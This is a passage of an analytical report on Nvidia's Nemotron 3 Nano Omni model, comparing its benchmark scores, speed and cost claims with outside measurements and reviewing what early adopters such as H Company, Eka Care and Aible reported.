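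Kim reports that Omni cost $14.27 per run on the tagging task, the lowest of the models tested, but doesn't say how many hours of video a run included, so a media company can't work out the cost per hour of footage. Nvidia claims that Omni was the fastest model on every task, but claims the lowest cost for only one. On at least one other task, a slower model was presumably cheaper. Nvidia also calls Omni the most cost-efficient *open* model on MediaPerf, which doesn't rule out a cheaper closed model.

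MediaPerf also measures quality, but Nvidia's blog post, which describes the benchmark as covering "quality, cost, and throughput", reports only the last two. Kim gives no quality scores either. Nvidia would probably have mentioned it if Omni had ranked first for quality, so it most likely didn't. The omission matters because a model can get through video faster by processing fewer frames or generating less text. A broadcaster that has to correct a quarter of the tags by hand may spend more on staff than it saves on computing.

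### Speed on hosted services

Many developers will use a hosted copy instead of their own GPU, and they are unlikely to get the 500 tokens per second that Nvidia measured for a single user on a B200. Artificial Analysis lists 248 tokens per second for the text-only Nemotron 3 Nano, on which Omni is based. When an open model's developer doesn't offer its own service, Artificial Analysis reports the median speed across hosts.

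Hosted speeds also change. Dataconomy's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B (Reasoning)*, a March 2026 entry in a model directory, lists 114 tokens per second for the same text model. At 248 tokens per second, an 8,000-token answer takes about 32 seconds, twice as long as at 500.

### Artificial Analysis' text scores

Artificial Analysis combines the results of several text benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Three model directories list its scores for Omni and credit the firm. LLMBase's page for Omni lists an index of 21.4, and its page *Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B (Reasoning)* lists 24.3 for the text model.

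The directories repeat the same data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and some of them copy carelessly. Dataconomy's page lists Omni's score on the science test GPQA as 469%. The correct figure is 46.9%, as given by both LLMBase and Design for Online's *NVIDIA* (2026). Design for Online specifies that this score is for GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the test. Dataconomy also advises against using Omni for fast work because of "a speed of 0 tok/sec", apparently treating a missing measurement as zero.

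Five of the benchmarks also appear in Nvidia's own comparison of the two models, so the scores can be checked against each other:

| Benchmark | Text model, Nvidia | Text model, Artificial Analysis | Omni, Nvidia | Omni, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 73.0 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 46.9 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 71.5 | 71.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| AA-LCR (long texts) | 35.9 | 33.7 | 41.0 | 35.7 |
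| SciCode (scientific programming) | 33.3 | 29.6 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 42.2 | 40.9 | 42.7 | 45.3 |

For the text model, Artificial Analysis' scores differ from Nvidia's by at most 4 points, so their methods seem to give about the same results, at least when nothing goes wrong. For Omni, the scores differ by 25 points on GPQA and 11 on IFBench.

The other three rows support Nvidia's comparison of Omni with the text model. In both sets of scores, Omni does better on long texts and customer service and slightly worse on scientific programming.

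Artificial Analysis also scores Omni well below the text model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines (5.3% against 10.2%), and on Terminal-Bench Hard, which tests work on a computer's command line (8.3% against 13.6%). The Terminal-Bench Hard result explains most of the gap in the firm's Coding Index (14.8 against 19.0), since the published numbers fit a formula that counts that test twice and SciCode once. Terminal-Bench Hard has only a few dozen tasks, so a 5-point difference is two or three tasks and could be chance.

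Design for Online also lists an Agentic Index of 26.8 for Omni, which equals the average of its scores on τ²-Bench and Terminal-Bench Hard. The same average for the text model is about 27.3. By this measure, adding image and audio processing barely reduced Omni's ability to use tools.

### What could explain the GPQA score

The 25-point gap on GPQA is too large to be chance. The Diamond set has 198 questions, so the gap is about 50 questions, more than five times the standard error of the difference. The model card lists GPQA among the training datasets, but memorisation can't explain the gap either, because if Omni had memorised the answers, it should have scored well in both tests.

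Artificial Analysis may have run some tests with reasoning off. That would lower scores most on hard science questions, and Omni's largest proportional losses are on GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench Hard. But it probably didn't do so in every test, because on a later version of the index the text model scores 15 with reasoning and 7 without it, a far larger drop than the one from 24.3 to 21.4.

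An output limit could also explain the lower score, because it can stop the model before it answers. If Omni was right 72.2% of the time when it finished, the limit would have to cut off 35% of its answers to lower the score to 46.9%.

A lower token count for Omni than for the text model would suggest that something cut Omni's reasoning short, but the published counts must come from different sets of tests. Dataconomy gives 79 million tokens for Omni on the whole index. Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano 30B A3B (Reasoning)* gives 180 million for the text model, but it lists that model's index score as 9, not 24.3.

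A fault in the serving software could have the same effect as a limit, for example if the software lost the final answer while separating it from the reasoning. Dataconomy's copy of the scores is dated 5 May, a week after the release, when support for Omni was still new. However, the fault would have to leave τ²-Bench unaffected, because Omni scored higher there than in Nvidia's own test.

Rounding the weights is a less likely cause. Artificial Analysis used the full BF16 weights for two larger models in the family, Nemotron 3 Super (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and Nemotron 3 Ultra (Artificial Analysis, *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced*, 2026). The directories don't specify the format for Omni, but even the smallest version lost less than half a point on average in Nvidia's tests of images, video and audio. Nvidia ran those tests with reasoning off, so the loss could be larger here, though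 hardly 25 points.

Nvidia's score may also be too high, or it may depend on settings other users wouldn't choose. The published evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

Almost anyone could narrow them down by running the 198 questions with reasoning on and off and counting the responses that stop before giving an answer. Kim puts the free allowance on OpenRouter at about 200 requests a day, just enough for one run. At LLMBase's listed price of $0.30 per million output tokens, a paid run would cost about $1.20 even if every response used the full 20,480 tokens that Nvidia recommends for reasoning and answer. A single run has a standard error of about 3 points, small enough to tell 47% from 72%.

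For a perception sub-agent, the IFBench result matters more than the GPQA result. A planner may request only two coordinates, and a reply in the wrong format can break the next step. Nvidia reports that Omni follows instructions better than the text model, but Artificial Analysis found it clearly worse at this, so developers have reason to check how often Omni returns the requested format before relying on it.

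### Which index the scores belong to

The text model has at least three Intelligence Index scores (24.3, 15 and 9), although the model hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis replaces the tests in its index as models improve, which changes the scale.

Omni's score of 21.4 is comparable with the text model's 24.3 because both are on the scale used in spring 2026, probably version 4.0. In March, Artificial Analysis scored Nemotron 3 Super at 36, 12 points above Nano, which is consistent with the 24.3 listed in the directories. The text model's score of 15 comes from version 4.1.1, which replaces the τ²-Bench and Terminal-Bench Hard tests in Omni's results with τ³-Banking and a newer edition of Terminal-Bench, and leaves out IFBench. Comparing Omni's 21.4 with that 15 would wrongly suggest that Omni is better at text.

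On the spring scale, Omni scored above the median of 15 that Dataconomy gives for open models of similar size, but far below the best. At the end of May, Artificial Analysis scored Google's Gemma 4 31B at 39 and Nemotron 3 Ultra at 48, apparently on the same scale. These scores fit Nvidia's advice to leave planning to a larger model.

Small open models have improved since then. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* now uses another scale, the Progress Index, and ranks Nanbeige4.3-33B and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B highest.

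Artificial Analysis also "partnered" with Nvidia to evaluate Ultra before its release. If that relationship had influenced its Omni results, they would presumably be better than Nvidia's own.

None of the benchmarks in the directories tests images, video or sound, so they don't cover the work Nvidia designed Omni to do. The official OCRBench v2 leaderboard is better outside evidence of how well Omni reads text in images.

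### Running it at home

Reports from individual users are anecdotal, but they help show what hardware the model needs. The programming blog 3h4x, in *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), describes running a 4-bit version in LM Studio, which took about 25 GB of memory. The post calls this comfortable on a Mac with 36 GB and tight on one with 32 GB. This version used a community format called GGUF, so Nvidia's accuracy results for its own NVFP4 format don't necessarily apply to it.

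The post also suggests that the FP8 version can run on an RTX 4090 with a shorter context. The weights take up 33 GB and that card has only 24 GB of memory, so even with a shorter context, part of the model would have to sit in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower.

The blogger ran three tests and considers half an hour with real prompts more informative than any table of benchmarks. A short trial like this is good for finding obvious problems, such as an unreadable file or a badly formatted reply, but it reveals little about reliability, because a model that succeeds only 37% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all three tests. To learn whether Omni misreads one invoice in ten or one in a hundred, a company would need to test it on several hundred invoices with known answers.

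## What the early adopters reported

Companies that run Omni on their own files and software can learn things the public benchmarks don't cover. In its launch announcement, Nvidia names 14 such companies in two groups:

- Adopting: Aible, Applied Scientific Intelligence, Eka Care, Foxconn, H Company, Palantir and Pyler
- Evaluating: Dell Technologies, Docusign, Infosys, K-Dense, Lila, Oracle and Zefr

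Nvidia doesn't define "adopting" and applies the word to at least one company, Eka Care, that had so far only tested the model. Press coverage made the difference between adopting and evaluating even less clear. Verdict wrote that the seven adopters had begun integrating Omni into their products, and Mujtaba's headline listed Oracle, which was evaluating the model, alongside the adopters Foxconn and Palantir.

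The announcement describes the work of only one of the 14, H Company, which also published detailed measurements of its own.

### H Company's Holotron 3 Nano

H Company is a French start-up that makes agents that operate software through the screen. It belongs to Nvidia's Inception programme for start-ups and had already built one model on Omni's predecessor. On the day Nvidia released Omni, H Company released Holotron 3 Nano, a version of Omni it had trained further on its private data.

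The training was small by the standards of the field. According to H Company's *Holotron3* (2026), the final model took about 3,000 GPU-hours on 128 H100s, or roughly one day, and processed 52 billion tokens, about a ninth as many as Nvidia's supervised stages. Aible, another adopter, reports spending $16.90 on 148 minutes of one H100. At that rate, 3,000 GPU-hours would cost about $20,500, excluding the data and any failed runs.

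H Company tested the model before and after this training:

| Test | Omni as released | Holotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (tasks on a desktop computer) | 49.8% | 76.7% |
| E-commerce (internal test) | 34.4% | 92.2% |
| Business software (internal test) | 28.6% | 85.5% |
| Collaboration software (internal test) | 23.6% | 68.5% |
| Workflows across several applications (internal test) | 3.97% | 27.0% |
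| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| OSWorld-G (finding items on a screen) | 67.3% | 72.0% |

OSWorld-Verified, a revised edition of OSWorld, has 361 tasks, according to a press release from the Chinese automation company Intelligence Indeed (2026). The 26.9-point gain therefore amounts to about 97 more completed tasks, far more than chance could produce. H Company's score for the unmodified Omni is also close to the 47.4 Nvidia reports and is a useful outside check on that figure.

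The gains on the internal tests are even larger, but H Company wrote those tests and chose the training data. If both drew on similar tasks, the scores overstate how well the model would handle unfamiliar software. H Company says the model improved most on tasks that span several applications. The score on those tasks rose almost sevenfold, the largest proportional gain of the four, but the gain in percentage points was the smallest, and Holotron still fails nearly three in four of them.

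Holotron finds buttons and menus only slightly better than Omni does, and on ScreenSpot-Pro the difference is negligible. Omni could evidently see the screen well enough already but often chose the wrong action, so most of the improvement must have come from learning what to do next.

This makes the case good evidence that Omni is a solid base for further training. It is much weaker evidence for the version Nvidia ships, which completed only about one in 25 of the workflows across several applications. It also doesn't test the sub-agent design, because Holotron both reads the screen and chooses the actions, with no larger planner directing it. None of the published tests involves audio.

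Omni was also not clearly a better base than Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which H Company had used for Holo3, released four weeks earlier. H Company's *Holo3* (2026) reports that the larger version scored 78.85% on OSWorld-Verified. The smaller version, with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, is the fairer comparison. It scored 77.8%, according to *H Company API*, a model list from the reseller Puter. That is 1.1 points above Holotron, or about four tasks, so the two are effectively tied.

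H Company also says Holotron performs about as well as two much more expensive closed models, GPT-5.5 (78.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4.7 (78.0%). The scores are too close to separate with 361 tasks. The cost comparison is less convincing because it uses output token prices, while an agent that reads screenshots consumes mostly input tokens. The cost per completed task would be more informative.

Other systems soon scored much higher. Intelligence Indeed puts the average human score at 72.36%, the record in May 2026 at 83.6%, and the score of its own Z-Agent in July at 90.2%.

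### A lead of 1.3 times

H Company chose Omni mainly for speed. It compared Holotron with Holo3 on two H100s, using vLLM's standard benchmark script and a simulated computer-use workload with ten concurrent requests. Holotron processed 16,800 tokens per second and took 16 seconds per request, compared with 13,000 tokens per second and 22 seconds for Holo3. Holotron's throughput was about 1.3 times Holo3's, far below the nine times in Nvidia's announcement.

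The totals almost certainly include input tokens. With ten requests running at once and each taking 16 seconds, 16,800 tokens per second works out to about 27,000 tokens per request. If all of those were output tokens, each request would be generating 1,680 per second, more than three times the speed Nvidia measured for a single user on a newer GPU.

Nvidia's ratio counts only output, and almost everything else about the two tests differs as well:

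| | H Company's test | Nvidia's test |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Holo3, built on Qwen3.5 | Qwen3-Omni |
| Tokens counted | Input and output | Output |
| Held equal | Ten requests at once | 50 tokens/s for each user |
| Task | Operating a computer | Long video, with 8,000-token answers |
| Hardware | Two H100s | One B200 |
| Number formats | Not stated | NVFP4 for Omni, FP8 for the rival |
| Lead | 1.3× | 9× |

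The results probably depend a great deal on which rival model Nemotron is compared with. Qwen3.5 has a hybrid architecture, as H Company points out, so additional users with long inputs should slow it less than they slow Qwen3-Omni.

The ratio is also smaller when the models are compared at the same number of requests than at the same speed per user. In the invented example of models A and B, A's lead shrinks from 8.3 times to 4.9 times if each model serves exactly ten users, because A could serve many more.

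H Company's *Holotron-12B* (2026) shows how much a speed comparison depends on the measure. It compares a model built on Omni's predecessor with the company's older, Qwen-based Holo2-8B, on one H100 with up to 100 requests at once. In a web-browsing test, the Nvidia-based model generated 149 tokens per second, 2.2 times as many as Holo2's 69. In a controlled test that counted input and output tokens together, it handled 8,900 per second, 1.7 times as many as Holo2's 5,100.

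The figures of 1.3 and 9 can therefore both be correct. But H Company's test is more relevant to a company choosing a model to operate software, because the workload is closer to that job and the rival model is newer.

Users of HoloTab, H Company's browser extension, gained even less. The model's average time per step fell from 2.0 seconds with Holo3 Flash to 1.7 with Holotron, which saves 9 seconds out of 60 on a 30-step task. In Nvidia's announcement, H Company's chief executive, Gautier Cloix, calls the change "a fundamental shift". A saving of 0.3 seconds per step is welcome but hardly supports that description. Cloix also says that interpreting full-HD screen recordings quickly "wasn't practical before". The company had already tested the previous Holotron on full-HD images, though these were stills.

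### H Company's return to Qwen

In April, H Company planned to train the larger Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra in the same way, but it built its next two model families on Qwen. H Company's *Holo3.1* (2026), published on 2 June, describes the first as "Based on the Qwen family". Theillard (2026) announced the second in *Holo4* on 28 September. Puter lists the two Holo4 versions as built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B.

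Holotron lost its place in the company's products over the same months. In early June, *HoloTab*, a hands-on review in the French publication Journal du Net, reported that the extension still offered Holotron, but as an older option for very basic tasks. The reviewer preferred Holo3.1 Flash for everyday use and considered the two equally fast, so Holotron no longer stood out for speed. By October, the text of H Company's developer page recommended Holo4 and also offered the Holo3 generation, but did not mention Holotron. In late November, the HoloTab demonstration on the company's home page showed Holo4.

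H Company doesn't explain the change in its announcements. One likely attraction is the range of sizes, since Holo3.1 comes in versions as small as 0.8 billion parameters for use on people's own devices. Another is that the newer Qwen models perform much better before H Company trains them. According to Puter, Qwen3.8-27B already scores 84.3% on OSWorld at that stage, well above Holotron's score after training. That model is dense, however, so it does far more arithmetic per token than Omni.

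H Company replaced the model but kept Nvidia's hardware and the NVFP4 number format. It used Nvidia's software to make the NVFP4 version of Holo3.1, and the two companies worked together on running it on the DGX Spark desktop machine, where the average time per step fell from 6.8 to 3.3 seconds.

### Eka Care's medical documents

Eka Care runs a health-records platform in India, where a patient's history may be spread across handwritten prescriptions, photographed lab reports and conversations in a mix of Hindi and English. Its argument for Omni, which resembles Nvidia's, is that a model can safely interpret a patient's remark that "sugar is up this month" only if it also has the blood-sugar result from the lab report and the diabetes drug on the prescription.

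EkaCare (2026), published the day before Omni's release, describes an early test of the model on two tasks. The first was to turn a photographed prescription or a consultation transcript into a structured medical record. The second was to extract results and reference ranges from multi-page lab reports, many of them poor scans. Without fine-tuning, Omni structured the information more accurately than the open models from which Eka Care had originally developed Parrotlet, its own series of medical models.

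Eka Care doesn't give scores, say how many documents it used or name those older models, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The comparison was also an easy one, because Omni only had to beat the models Parrotlet was built from. Eka Care says only that a fine-tuned Omni "could match or exceed" Parrotlet itself, which suggests that the untuned model didn't.

The company interprets the result as evidence that learning from sound and images together improves reasoning about both. The test can't establish this, because Omni's newer language model may alone explain its win. Omni apparently received the consultations as transcripts, in which case the test didn't involve its audio processing at all. The company planned to fine-tune Omni on recordings in Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali but had not yet done so. That plan is ambitious, since Nvidia supports the model only in English.

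### Aible's headline

Aible sells AibleClaw, a system for running agents over long periods under a company's control. The October 2026 version of a page on Aible's website has the headline "AibleClaw Now Powered by NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Nano Omni", but the text below it is about a different model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The results on the page, including a speed 57% higher than that of a Qwen model, are for Lightning. Aible probably reused an older page without changing the headline.

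The headline is evidence that Aible announced support for Omni, but the page doesn't describe what Omni did in the product. Aible calls AibleClaw with Nemotron 3 Super its most popular option for customers whose machines have no internet connection. In a June press release, Aible (2026) added support for Nemotron 3 Ultra and proposed using that model's output to train the smaller Super and Nano. Aible is clearly a committed user of the Nemotron family, but that doesn't show that it has used Omni.

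Aible once trained a mixture-of-experts model of similar size to Lightning on 800 rows of a customer's data, and the improvement was inconsequential. With Lightning and a newer training recipe from Nvidia, 400 rows were enough for a 20% improvement. A company hoping to adapt Omni cheaply with a small dataset may therefore not see the gains that H Company did.

### Companies known only by name

Nvidia's announcement names Applied Scientific Intelligence, Foxconn, Palantir and Pyler but doesn't describe what they built. The Next Web mentions factory-floor vision as a use for the model, which would suit Foxconn, an electronics manufacturer, but that doesn't show that Foxconn has a working system.

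The announcement is equally brief about the seven evaluators. Dell, one of the seven, later distributed the model. By July 2026, its catalogue on Hugging Face included the FP8 version, with Nvidia's model card and a list of suitable Dell machines, from servers with L40S, H100 or H200 GPUs to a small desktop computer. This shows that Dell wanted to sell hardware for running Omni, but not that Dell uses Omni in its own business or that any customer bought a machine for it. The same caution applies to Oracle, which Nvidia listed at launch as a cloud host for the model.

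The list shows only that Docusign, Infosys, K-Dense, Lila and Zefr were interested in Omni in April 2026, not that they had committed to using it. A company can evaluate a model for an afternoon and reject it. It is unclear whether any of the five later put Omni into service.

### Download counts

Nvidia's announcement credits the Nemotron 3 family with over 50 million downloads "in the past year". Nvidia published the figure the day it released Omni, so it can't measure demand for Omni. The figure is also odd because the first Nemotron 3 model was less than five months old at the time, and Nvidia includes Ultra in the family, although Ultra came out five weeks later. Nvidia may have counted earlier generations as well.

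On 24 June 2026, the Hugging Face page for H Company's *Holotron-3-Nano* showed 419 downloads over the previous month. The page for the company's Qwen-based *Holo3 35B A3B* (2026) showed 75,006 on 23 May. Both counts cover roughly the second month after release, and the models are similar in size and score about the same on OSWorld-Verified. Developers who wanted to run one of H Company's models themselves evidently preferred Holo3 by a wide margin.

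Even so, neither count shows how many people use the models. An automated system may download the same files every time it starts a new server, while a company can download a model once and serve a million people with it. People who used Holotron through HoloTab didn't download it at all. Omni's users would be even harder to count, because Nvidia publishes each of the three number formats as a separate download, and many people use the model through hosts or run copies that others have converted.
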